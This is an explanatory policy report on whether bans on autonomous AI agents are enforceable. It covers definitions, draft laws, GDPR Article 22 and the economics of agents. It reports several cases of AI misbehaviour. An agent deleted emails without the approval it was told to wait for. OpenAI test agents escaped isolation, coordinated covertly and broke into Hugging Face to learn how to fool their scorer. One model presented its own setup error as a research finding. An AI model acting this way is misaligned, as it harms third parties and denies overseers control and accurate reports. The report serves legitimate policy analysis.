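# Can bans or moratoria on autonomous AI agents be enforced under commercial pressure?

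## What AI agents are and why some people want them banned

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, while an agent can also use it to send an email, change a file or buy a ticket. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024, and people soon began to argue about how much agents should do without a person's approval. Some researchers and legislators want to ban the most autonomous agents, or to pause their development until safety rules exist. But companies and office workers earn money and save time with agents, which gives them a reason to break a ban.

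### From a model to an agent

A developer turns a language model into an agent by giving it a loop, tools, memory and permissions. The loop is an ordinary program that sends the model a description of the task, carries out whatever action the reply specifies, adds the result to the description and sends it all back. The program repeats this until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or it reaches a limit on time or money. Tools are the actions the program can take for the model, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running code. Memory is the text the program carries over from one round to the next, so that the model has a record of earlier rounds. Permissions are the passwords and access rights the user has granted, and they largely determine how much harm a mistake can do.

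Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to clear her inbox and book her trip to a conference in New York. The model first requests a search of the mailbox, and the program returns forty subject lines. Over the next rounds the model picks out newsletters to archive, an invoice to forward to the accounts department and an invitation with the conference dates. It requests the calendar, finds a clash and writes to a colleague to move a meeting. Then it searches for flights and hotels, compares prices and enters the company's card number. The agent takes dozens of steps to carry out her one-sentence instruction, and she approves none of them unless someone has built in a pause for her approval.

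Any of those steps can go wrong. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books a much more expensive one than the user expected. Its lawyers also warn of prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them because it does not reliably distinguish its user's words from anyone else's. An agent that sorts an inbox is exposed to this because it reads messages from strangers.

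The inbox half of the example has a real counterpart. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main mailbox. She had told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). According to her account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost the instruction when its software condensed its memory to save space. Her order to ask first was only text in that memory, while the agent's permission to delete emails was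 set elsewhere and remained in force.

### What a ban would forbid, and at which point

A ban forbids building, selling or using something, with no end date. A moratorium does the same until a set date or until a stated condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US proposal that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains both. It would permanently forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

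A ban or moratorium is enforceable when the authorities can find violations, trace them to someone, and punish or stop them often enough that most of those it covers comply. Tax law meets this standard in many countries even though some people cheat. The standard is still demanding because each part can fail separately. For example, an inspector may see that an agent has done something forbidden but not know whose agent it was.

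A ban can apply at four points. A ban on building forbids a company from training or testing a given kind of agent, even on its own premises. A ban on release lets the company build the agent but not sell or publish it. A ban on use leaves the agent on the market but forbids it in a given setting, such as a school, a ministry or a law office. A ban on access keeps agents out of a particular platform, such as a bank's website or an online shop, whatever the law allows elsewhere.

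The point at which a ban applies determines who has to obey it and who can notice a breach. Few companies train the most capable models, so a ban on building them would bind few companies, but outsiders see little of the work because it happens on private computers. Release is public, so it is much easier to observe. A ban on use applies to every pupil, clerk or lawyer in the setting, and each can break it in private. A platform can monitor who accesses it, provided it can tell an agent from a human customer.

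### The case against full autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person choosing or approving each step. In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company whose online platform lets developers store and share AI models, made a detailed case against building the most autonomous agents. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), defines an AI agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". Such software works out its own steps for the situation at hand, in surroundings whose response nobody can fully predict. The paper ranks systems on five levels by how much control the user and the developer have given up. The levels look like this when applied to the sales manager's inbox.

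| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | What the model determines | What people still determine | Inbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | Summarises an email for the manager to read |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works | Sends invoices one way and newsletters another |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the program does overall | Fills in the dates of a flight search |
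| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which tools exist | Sorts the mail, checks the calendar, books the trip |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, in the fullest case | Writes its own program for a booking site that it had no tool for |

To judge these levels, Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the promised benefits and feared harms under fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and asked how each value is affected as autonomy rises. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level, while others grow with autonomy. A simple processor that produces a false statement only displays a wrong sentence, but in a multi-step agent the same false statement can lead to the wrong choice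 of tool, and the error then affects every later step. Actions that look harmless individually can also combine into a harmful result. An agent that uses the same screens as a person can delete files, impersonate its user or spend money on a stored card without triggering a warning. People are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time, which makes all these risks worse.

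The security argument carries the most weight, because developers lose control over the agent's code at the highest level of autonomy. At every level up to the multi-step agent, they control the code that the agent can reach and can, for instance, block all communication with outsiders. Once an agent writes and runs new code, it can open security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared one warning system with another.

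Benefits can rise with autonomy too. Mitchell and colleagues find that assistance, efficiency and the relevance of results can all improve as an agent needs less guidance, and they allow that equity and perhaps environmental sustainability might as well. If risks and benefits both grow, rising risk alone does not settle whether to ban these agents. One would need to know which grows faster, and the paper contains no measurements of either, only ratings based on judgements drawn from the literature. Some advocates want full autonomy as part of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. They expect it to help with climate change, hunger and economic growth. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system as well.

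People disagree less about agents with intermediate autonomy than the paper's title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, which keep some human control, as a better balance of risk and benefit, and so does anyone who argues that supervision is enough. But supervision has to work, and it can fail. Yue asked for the kind of approval step that is supposed to make a multi-step agent safe, and the agent went ahead without it.

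It is also unclear what the top level includes. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues place any agent that creates and runs new code there, but in their text they reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that writes and tests programs inside a sealed-off computer fits the table's definition but not the text's. A legislator who used the table's definition would ban a standard tool of software firms. A ban based on the text would cover only agents that can get past their limits, and a developer may not learn that an agent can do this until it has done so.

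The four researchers recommend something milder than a statutory ban. They want developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy, engineers and policymakers to build dependable override mechanisms and set boundaries for what agents may do, and researchers to find ways of verifying that an agent stays within those boundaries. They propose no penalty and no enforcing body. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position on full autonomy. The economist Daron Acemoglu raises an objection that doesn't depend on agents malfunctioning. He argues that if everyone sends an agent to fight their disputes, each agent will push the conflict to the brink. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, because an AI trained to win that game never swerves. Acemoglu would rather have AI advise people who make the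 decisions themselves.

### The July 2026 incident

Seventeen months after the paper appeared, Hugging Face, which employed the paper's authors, became the victim of the best-documented case of agents escaping control. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Without being told to, the agents got around the isolation, found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

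The most careful count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would look correct, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their assumption was wrong, and OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort did not improve the score.

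METR's numbers are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period under review and could redact non-public information. The damage to Hugging Face is clearer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

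OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, counting from 11 July, when the attack began in earnest, or a week counting from its peak, which came by 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack within days and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation at OpenAI, which found the link on 20 July and went public the next day. Sanders's office speaks of "nearly two weeks", which fits a count from 8 July, when the agents rebuilt their message board. The first signs came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using such a board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff judged it no reason to stop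 the test.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a ban could be hard to enforce. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it still could not tell which model was behind the attack or whether that model ran on a supplier's servers or the attacker's own machines. OpenAI identified the model by examining its own systems. A developer with something to hide, or with poorer records, might never have disclosed that information.

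The incident also shows that a ban's effect depends on the stage at which it applies. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the intrusion, so a ban on release, or on use in some workplace or school, would not have covered it. Breaking into Hugging Face was already forbidden. Only a rule about building and testing could have applied to these agents before the intrusion.

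OpenAI concludes instead that better safeguards would have been enough. It found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company ran these tests itself, with hindsight, and staff had carried on after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* attributes those cases to internet access that the companies had given the agents by mistake.

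Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described the hack as a rallying cry for regulation in Congress. Within days, six members of the House of Representatives proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. By September, Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI sixteen questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the agents' messages when they announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September.

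The hack does not account for all the legislation that followed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to let the government order dangerous models shut down, came out two days after OpenAI's admission, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that its draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the hack. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that a separate bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in September owed more to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction than to the hack.

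### Restrictions in force at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a general ban on autonomous AI agents. This is firm for the United States and the European Union but less certain elsewhere. Existing restrictions are narrower, and most concern something other than autonomy.

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the risks of their systems under threat of large fines or even bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Digital Journal, 2026). It also prohibits certain practices outright. The newest prohibition, in effect since 2 December, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.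 The prohibition covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system, whether it is an agent or a simple image generator.

The closest the United States has come to a ban on release was an improvised order. After researchers found a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to temporarily shut off access to two of the company's models. According to The Next Web, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act thought the export law was an awkward fit. The order applied to particular models and did not limit how autonomous an agent may be.

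Bans on use are easier to find. New York City announced in September 2026 that it was barring generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in school through eighth grade. Norway had acted three months earlier, according to *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026). Such rules cover an agent built on a language model, but only in school and only because it is generative AI.

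A bill in Congress would require large online platforms to admit agents from registered providers on the same terms as human users. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, and he cited the Hugging Face incident in presenting it. The bill's main example is shopping by agents. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues had noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own.

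## How a law could tell a forbidden agent from a permitted assistant

A ban on autonomous agents needs a definition that a company can apply before it sells a product and an inspector can apply afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" one way in their table and another way in their text, which shows how easily a definition can shift. Researchers and legislators have proposed four other ways to identify a forbidden agent: by the user's role, by a score taken from inside the model, by what the system can do, and by specific acts it must not perform. Each would permit some dangerous agents or ban some harmless ones.

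### By the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its running example uses the same model, tools and request (research on generative AI) at every level. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and answers questions while the agent works, and can pause it but may be unable to take over. An approver signs off on what the agent proposes, and an observer watches.

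On this account, autonomy is a design decision, which is attractive for a legislator. A company can comply without making its model less capable, because even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue so that other developers know how an agent behaves, but they don't propose a ban.

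The levels are a weak basis for a ban because a more autonomous agent isn't necessarily more dangerous. Feng and colleagues contrast an agent that runs all day unsupervised, using only a calculator, with one that has many tools but asks for feedback. A ban on the highest level would forbid the first agent but permit the second, which could do real damage.

The word "user" is also a problem, because in this scheme it means whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent. A company could satisfy a rule that demands an approver by having a second agent approve the first one's work, so a statute would have to specify a human being. An approval step also doesn't show which level an agent is at, since even at the operator level the agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user agrees. The operator and approver levels differ in who planned the work, and an inspector can't tell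 that from a record of clicks.

Many products also let the customer choose how often the agent asks for approval. A customer who switches off the confirmation prompts turns a product that was lawful when the developer sold it into a forbidden one. A law could partly avoid this problem by grading decisions instead of whole agents, as China does with its three tiers.

### By a measured score

An inspector's job would be easier if autonomy could be measured with a number, as speed and blood alcohol are. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), by Boddy and Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposes taking such a measurement from inside the model. It divides agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps to its own preferences from one task to the next. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions when it could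 have asked. Goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy where necessary.

Boddy and Joseph propose "agency sliders", controls that would adjust traits such as an agent's persistence. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes text. Researchers would run the model through scenarios that call for more or less persistence and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the persistence from those numbers. One such probe would score the agent as it works. Another would supply a direction, v, and the software would push the model's internal state, h, in that direction by replacing it with h + αv. A feedback loop would adjust α until the score reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph would set the units so that an α of 1 moves the score by one standard deviation on a fixed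 set of test tasks, which is meant to give a setting the same meaning in every model.

A legislature could then set a ceiling and ban anyone from developing or deploying a system above it, with lower ceilings for sensitive uses. Boddy and Joseph compare this to emission standards and to thresholds for nuclear material. The properties they chose to measure are sensible. For example, many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had impossible tasks and kept looking for ways around them, which fits any reasonable definition of goal persistence.

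But nobody has shown that the score exists. Boddy and Joseph present no experiment, acknowledge that their approach needs empirical validation, and don't claim that three dimensions are enough. They modeled their approach on 2024 work in which other researchers found and adjusted a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A chatbot can guess those traits from a single conversation, but persistence unfolds over hundreds of steps and may not correspond to any one direction in the model's internal numbers.

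Even a perfect probe would miss the part of autonomy that lies outside the model. Summer Yue's agent could delete her emails because of a permission set in its software outside the model. The surrounding program also determines whether an agent waits for a click before it sends a message, and the model's internal state may be identical either way. A legislature would also have to set three limits on autonomy for each use, instead of one. Boddy and Joseph, for example, would want an agent in critical infrastructure to have high persistence, for reliability, but low independence.

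Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive model would find it harder to fake its internal numbers than its answers, which is plausible. But the company that trains the model could still cheat by training it until the probe gives a low reading, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly during emissions tests.

### By capability or outcome

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines forbidden systems by what they can do, regardless of whether they are supervised. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. One covers any system that can "match or exceed" people's thinking in many fields, or that someone could "easily" alter to do so. The other covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

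The threshold seems to have risen before the bill was introduced on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026) also uses "exceeds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* and doesn't mention matching human performance.

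That small change could decide whether the ban covers ordinary office agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the wording of 3 September would ban it, along with every email assistant that runs on it. The later wording would require a prosecutor to prove more. A prosecutor would quote Brockman's remark, even though a company president's claim on launch day isn't a measurement.

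The word "easily" widens the definition further. An ordinary loop and a few tools turn a language model into an agent, and a modest amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Both are modifications, and the sponsors' summary has no test for whether a modification counts as easy. The clause on easy alteration doesn't appear in press accounts of the bill as introduced.

The bill's pause on "advanced" AI has a much clearer boundary. Stan gives it as 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train the model. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion fragments. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the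 hardware and the time used.

The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders defines "advanced" AI by the size of the model, regardless of autonomy. The definition covers an assistant that only drafts replies if it runs on a large model, but excludes an agent that acts unattended on a small one. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the bill's threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and a pause on development need not switch off products already on sale. But Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Read literally, that could include a small software firm whose email assistant runs on someone else's model.

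The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify one's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because tests have already caught current models deceiving people, as Boddy and Joseph note, and the agents in the July incident set out to fool a scorer. If deception alone triggers the ban, the models behind many office agents would be illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. This is a strong objection to a ban on precursors but a much weaker one to a duty to monitor them.

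Lawyers object more generally that nobody can apply definitions of this kind in advance. US courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people must guess what it forbids. A developer can count operations before training a model but can't know what the model will be able to do until afterwards, when any forbidden capability already exists. There is no safe test for "the disempowerment of humanity" even after training. The penalties make this worse, because Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, for companies.

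Staged approval partly answers the objection. Medicine regulators also can't know outcomes beforehand, so they require trials in stages and withhold approval until the results are in. The bill includes some similar steps. Developers would submit plans before they begin, and the department would monitor systems throughout their life. Once the department had published tests, a company could at least know which result would make its system a forbidden one. Until then, the definition is better suited to a licensing decision than to a criminal trial. Cappelletti reported that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December.

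### By forbidden act

Rep. Ro Khanna of California has taken a narrower approach in the Human Control Over AI Act, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes using CNBC's account of Khanna's own summary. The bill would forbid models that recursively self-improve, meaning that each version helps to make a better one, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. This would be a moratorium, ending once federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Khanna was still planning the bill in late September, and it is unclear whether he has introduced it since. At the state level, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills*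 (2026) reported on 7 December that a state senator had proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

The main advantage of this definition is that it excludes ordinary office agents. An email assistant, for example, doesn't rewrite its own model or off switch. Inspectors can also look for these acts in a log, because acts leave traces that capabilities don't.

The acts themselves are harder to define than they look. Self-replication is another common candidate for a ban, but online services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and an agent may hand parts of a job to other agents running the same model. A workable law would have to forbid copying without permission, and applying it would depend on who gave permission for what. (Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent also rests on permission and doesn't require a definition of autonomy.)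 Self-improvement is just as hard to define. An agent that keeps notes on its mistakes improves without any change to its model. A developer may have a model write the training code for its successor while an engineer approves each change, and whether that counts as self-improvement depends on how much the engineer contributes.

The clause on controls is hard to apply to Yue's inbox. The instruction to ask first disappeared without any person removing it, so a court would have to decide whether the agent had changed its controls "on its own".

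A ban on acts also applies only after the act, as the laws against hacking did in July. Khanna's plan would partly address this by putting independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and setting standards for sealed test environments. Those measures, rather than the list of forbidden acts, would let an inspector step in early.

### The European rule on "solely" automated decisions

Europe has years of experience with a law that depends on whether a person took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and had a forerunner in a 1995 directive. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application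 and recruitment without human intervention. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

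The word "solely" weakens the rule because, read literally, it lets a company escape by having an employee confirm whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The question is then how well the person did the job, which is much harder to prove than whether a person took part. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account that staff had reviewed accusations of fraud before the company cut off several drivers. Two years later, the appeal court found in the same dispute that the human part had been little more than symbolic.

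The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on Article 22 until December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the bureau would not have to explain it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

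After SCHUFA, companies can less easily use nominal human review to avoid the rules on automated decisions, because a final signature no longer protects whoever effectively made the decision earlier. The ruling also leaves companies unsure how much reliance on an automated output counts as drawing "strongly" on it.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make most kinds of significant decision by automated means alone if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The general prohibition survives mainly for sensitive data. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers specify what that means. Much less now depends on that test, because the law permits most solely automated decisions.

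### One email assistant, five settings

Suppose a recruiter uses an email assistant to handle job applications. The model and the mailbox stay the same, and only the setting changes.

| Setting | User's role | Agency ceiling | Superintelligence ban | Self-modification ban | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts a reply on request; she edits and sends it | Operator | Probably below | Depends on the model | Outside | Outside |
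| 2. Ranks applications and drafts replies; she does part of the work and can take over | Collaborator | Unknown | Depends on the model | Outside | Outside, unless she leans heavily on the ranking |
| 3. Follows a plan she has commented on, asks about doubtful cases and rejects the clear ones | Consultant | Unknown | Depends on the model | Outside | Inside for the clear rejections |
| 4. Picks whom to reject, writes the emails and waits for her click | Approver | Unknown, probably as in 5 | Depends on the model | Outside | Outside only if her review is real |
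| 5. Does the same without waiting | Observer | Unknown | Depends on the model | Outside | Inside |

Under the superintelligence ban, the recruiter's supervision makes no difference. If the ban covers the underlying model, even the drafting tool is illegal. The self-modification ban covers none of the five settings. Article 22 doesn't track the degree of autonomy either. The third setting is less autonomous than the fourth, yet it is the third that rejects some applicants without human review. Article 22 can also cover the second setting. If the recruiter never opens the folder of low-ranked applications, then after SCHUFA a rejected applicant can argue that the ranking was the decision.

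The only difference between the fourth and fifth settings is a click to approve the assistant's decisions. Without that click, the assistant breaks both a ban on the observer level and Article 22. Adding it avoids the ban and perhaps Article 22 too, but may change nothing for the applicants. If there are 200 rejections and a proper look at each takes three minutes, real review takes ten hours, which is the labour the company bought the assistant to save. Approving the whole batch takes a second, so a company under pressure to cut costs has every reason to approve it without review.

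A law could require companies to record how long each review took and how often the reviewer overruled the assistant. Two hundred approvals in one second would be good evidence that nobody really reviewed them. A low rate of overruling is harder to interpret, since the recruiter may be inattentive or the assistant may be right. An inspector could find out which by planting a few applications that the assistant is bound to reject wrongly and counting how many of those rejections the recruiter overturns.

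## What companies and workers gain by using agents, and whether penalties outweigh it

Reviewing 200 rejections properly would take the recruiter ten hours. If her time costs the company $40 an hour, approving them unread saves $400 a batch, or about $20,000 a year at one batch a week. The company gains far more than that from the email assistant as a whole, but it could keep most of that gain while obeying a rule on human review. A penalty therefore only has to outweigh the additional gain from breaking the rule, which depends on what agents cost and how often their work is good enough to use unchecked.

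### What an agent's work is worth

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether agents can do freelance work that a paying client would accept. The projects include ring designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

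When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

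The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. These budgets allow a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose a company would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. It tries an agent first and hires the freelancer only if the agent fails. Its average saving per project is

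qH − A − C

where q is the automation rate, H the freelancer's fee, A the cost of the agent and C the cost of checking its work. With A at $150 and C at $50, the company loses $185 a project at the 2025 rate and $105 at Fable 5's rate. At 41.3% it saves $48. In little more than a year, trying the agent first has gone from a waste of money to a small profit.

The real saving may be larger, because $150 was a limit that most projects didn't reach. A company can also pick the work that agents do well, which isn't always the shortest work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Agents still couldn't transcribe music, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

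In routine office work, the gain depends much more on leaving the agent alone. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra, which it has since replaced, as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary computer, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. A clerk loses almost none of that time if she can walk away, but if she has to approve each step, she might as well do the task herself.

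The price of the computing is modest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Reading makes up most of the bill because the agent sends the whole record back to the model every round. Suppose a task takes 40 rounds, the record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a round, and the model writes 500 tokens a round. The model reads 1.76 million tokens and writes 20,000, for about $15 before any discount for repeated text. If the clerk's time costs $40 an hour, the agent pays for itself by saving 23 minutes. Cheaper models are available, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

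Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding is rising sharply, as one would expect. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the newsletter, estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

In China, demand for agents came first from developers, small businesses and enthusiasts. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, spread through the country early in the year. Previously, anyone who wanted an agent had to write the loop, manage the passwords and handle the errors. OpenClaw packages all of this in free software that a non-technical user can install in under an hour with some guidance. It takes instructions through messaging services such as WeChat and keeps working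 while the user is offline. A ban on such a product would have to deter a great many people who each gain a little from using it.

### How much of the work still needs checking

Epoch AI has tried to hand its own jobs to agents, with much less success than AI companies' sales figures might suggest. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

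One of the failures shows why an unattended agent is risky even when nothing dramatic happens. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who read the finished report without checking the set-up could have accepted this false conclusion.

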